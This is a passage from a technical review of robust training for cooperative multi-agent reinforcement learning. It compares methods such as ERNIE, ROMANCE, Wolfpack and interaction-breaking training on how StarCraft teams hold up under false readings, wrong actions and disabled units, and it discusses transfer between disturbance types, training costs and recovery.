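| M3DDPG | – | – | Failed | Trained, small changes only | – |
| ERNIE | Helped | Trained | Mixed | – | Helped |
| EIR-MAPPO | Helped | – | Trained, helped | – | – |
| ROMANCE | Helped | – | Trained, helped | – | Unclear |
| Wolfpack | Helped | – | Trained, helped | – | Helped |
| Interaction-breaking | Helped | Trained, helped | Trained, helped | – | Helped |
| Robust value factorisation | – | Helped if $\rho$ was small | – | – | Trained, helped |

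No method has a reported result for large disturbances to every agent's actions at once. The entries for M3DDPG and EIR-MAPPO come from 2023 experiments and are mainly of historical interest. Most of the other entries are based on Lee and colleagues' comparison.

### Does the protection transfer?

Lee and colleagues trained QMIX teams under different disturbances and tested every team under all of them. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over six StarCraft battles. The false readings affect one randomly chosen unit at each step, and the wrong actions come from ROMANCE's attackers. In one of the last two tests, one unit stands still, and in the other, every unit starts with 15 per cent less health.

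| Training | No disturbance | False readings | Wrong actions | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | Unit disabled | Less health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 | 66 |
| Random sensor noise | 97 | 87 | 73 | 55 | 5 | 31 | 71 |
| Random actions | 97 | 79 | 81 | 60 | 5 | 33 | 67 |
| Aimed false readings | 97 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 | 33 | 77 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 85 | 72 | 55 | 7 | 29 | 73 |
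| ROMANCE | 98 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 | 73 |
| Wolfpack | 98 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 | 79 |
| Interaction-breaking | 99 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 88 |

Some protection transfers between disturbance types. Training with random sensor noise raised the win rate by 13.2 points when agents received false readings and by 4.5 points when they took wrong actions. Training with random actions raised it by 12.7 points under wrong actions and by 4.8 points under false readings. In both cases, the gain under the other type was a little over a third of the gain under the type used in training.

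The gains were less even with aimed disturbances. Training with aimed false readings added 23.2 points when the test also used them, but only 2.9 when it used wrong actions. ROMANCE added 20.6 points with wrong actions and 10.4 with false readings.

The small gains are uncertain. The paper reports five training runs per result, but some of its figures are more consistent with three. For example, three runs would produce 1.00 ± 1.80 if two won none of their 32 test battles and the third won one. Assuming three runs, the 2.9-point gain has a standard error of about 4 points and may be due to chance, while the 10.4-point gain is about four times its standard error.

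Protection should transfer more easily from actions to observations than the reverse, because a false reading does harm only through the action it causes. An attacker who fully controls the agent could choose that action or a worse one. A team that can withstand the worst takeover of any one member should therefore do at least as well when that member's sensors fail.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* reports that EIR-MAPPO held up when one agent received false readings, although it had trained only against wrong actions. This contradicts the claim sometimes made that such training leaves it weak to observation disturbances. RMAAC, which had trained against false readings, withstood those but failed against wrong actions. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's reward was about 6 per cent higher than the other methods' in a simple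 matrix game and a foraging task, and 25 per cent higher in StarCraft.

But those tests disturbed only one agent at a time. If every drone misreads its position, no unaffected drone is left to compensate, and the argument about takeovers no longer applies. EIR-MAPPO could still be weak in that case.

The same experiments support the claim that M3DDPG fails when one agent goes badly wrong. In a StarCraft battle of four marines against three, one hostile marine drew two of its teammates away and left the last one facing all three enemies. M3DDPG trains against small changes to every partner's actions, so this test differed from training in both the number of faulty agents and the size of the fault. Ordinary MADDPG teams were also easy to mislead, so part of the weakness may come from the underlying algorithm.

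It is still unknown whether training against disturbances to a certain number of agents protects a team when a different number are affected. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, every other method won at most 14 per cent of battles under the interaction-breaking attack, which hides teammates across the whole team. But that attack is also a new kind of disturbance and a very severe one, so the low win rates may not be due to the number of agents affected. A cleaner experiment would train with one faulty agent, then test with the same average number of wrong actions spread over the whole team.

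Qu and colleagues' StarCraft test gives another example of training against one type of disturbance helping against another. Their teams trained for a changed environment, and small values of $\rho$ improved the win rate when every agent received noisy enemy positions. The theoretical guarantee doesn't explain this improvement, because the noise affected every reading and so put the battle outside the set of environments that a small $\rho$ allows.

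### Training on several types at once

Teams trained with the interaction-breaking method, which combines false readings with wrong actions, had the best or second-best average in every test. They also did well in conditions absent from their training. With one unit disabled, they won 80 per cent of battles, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary teams. This makes sense because the training, like the loss of a unit, leaves agents without help from teammates they would normally rely on.

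When Lee and colleagues removed either the observation attack or the action attack from training, the win rate with a disabled marine fell substantially. Multi-modal curriculum training, a 2023 approach, also combines types of uncertainty and raises the difficulty in stages. Neither example shows that every mixture of disturbances would work, and when Lee and colleagues replaced the zeroed features with aimed errors, the win rate in the eight-marine battle fell from 88.4 to 38.5 per cent.

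The comparison probably favours the new method, because Lee and colleagues tuned its group size and number of hidden features for each battle. They did so partly with tests that disabled a unit, so the disabled-unit test was not fully held out. Better settings might also have helped the rival methods, as they did for ERNIE in the Li study. But tuning alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 25 to 80 per cent. The method also worked with MAPPO in three battles, where the win rate under the method's own attack rose from 5–11 per cent to at least 95 per cent.

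A team that withstands several attacks can still fail against a more damaging one. AdapAM, the attack that switches victims, cut the win rate of even a team trained with ROMANCE to zero.

### What robust training costs

In the load example, caution costs 4 points when drone 2 is healthy and saves 5 when it fails. More generally, if a robust policy loses $c$ points without a fault and gains $g$ points with one, it is worth using when the probability of a fault exceeds

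$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

Giving up a little performance can therefore be worthwhile even when faults are rare. If the policy gives up 1 point in normal operation to save 50 when a fault occurs, it does better on average once the probability of a fault exceeds about 2 per cent.

In Lee and colleagues' main battles, robust training did not visibly reduce performance, but ordinary teams already won 97 per cent of the time, so harder tasks are more informative. In SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark that randomises teams and starting positions, ordinary teams won 54 per cent of battles on average without any attack, and interaction-breaking teams won 69 per cent. Many of these figures appear to come from only two training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Other robust methods sometimes did worse than ordinary training. In one SMACv2 battle, training with random actions lowered the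 win rate from 45 to 36 per cent.

Qu and colleagues also found that robust training sometimes improved performance in the training environment. They suggest it reduces errors caused by agents' limited views and separate decisions.

This is consistent with the argument about conservatism. No policy can beat the best undisturbed policy when nothing goes wrong, so robust training can improve undisturbed performance only where ordinary training has fallen short of that policy. Engineers using today's algorithms benefit from the improvement, but it may shrink as ordinary training gets better. Too much caution still does harm, as in Qu and colleagues' StarCraft tests, where the win rate under noise rose with $\rho$ at first and then fell.

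A more predictable drawback is that training takes more computing time. Across four battles, Lee and colleagues needed an average of 47 hours to train an ordinary team, 51 with ERNIE, 56 with the interaction-breaking method and about 100 each with ROMANCE and Wolfpack.

### Almost no tests of recovery

The experiments with EIR-MAPPO, interaction-breaking training and robust value factorisation all measure performance while the problem lasts. The faulty agent stays faulty, the disabled unit stays immobile and the building stays in its new climate. Li and colleagues did measure the resilience of ERNIE teams, but they compared different training settings, so their result doesn't show whether ERNIE helps a team recover.

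Robust training could even slow recovery. EIR-MAPPO assumes that an agent's type never changes during an episode, so its belief network gets no training on faulty partners that recover. Suppose the two drones face the load decision at every step, and drone 2 makes five odd turns in a row before its fault clears. Even with exact Bayesian updating, drone 1 would need to see 13 normal moves before its belief that drone 2 is faulty fell below 44 per cent. Until then it would carry the load alone, and the team would score 6 points per step instead of 10.
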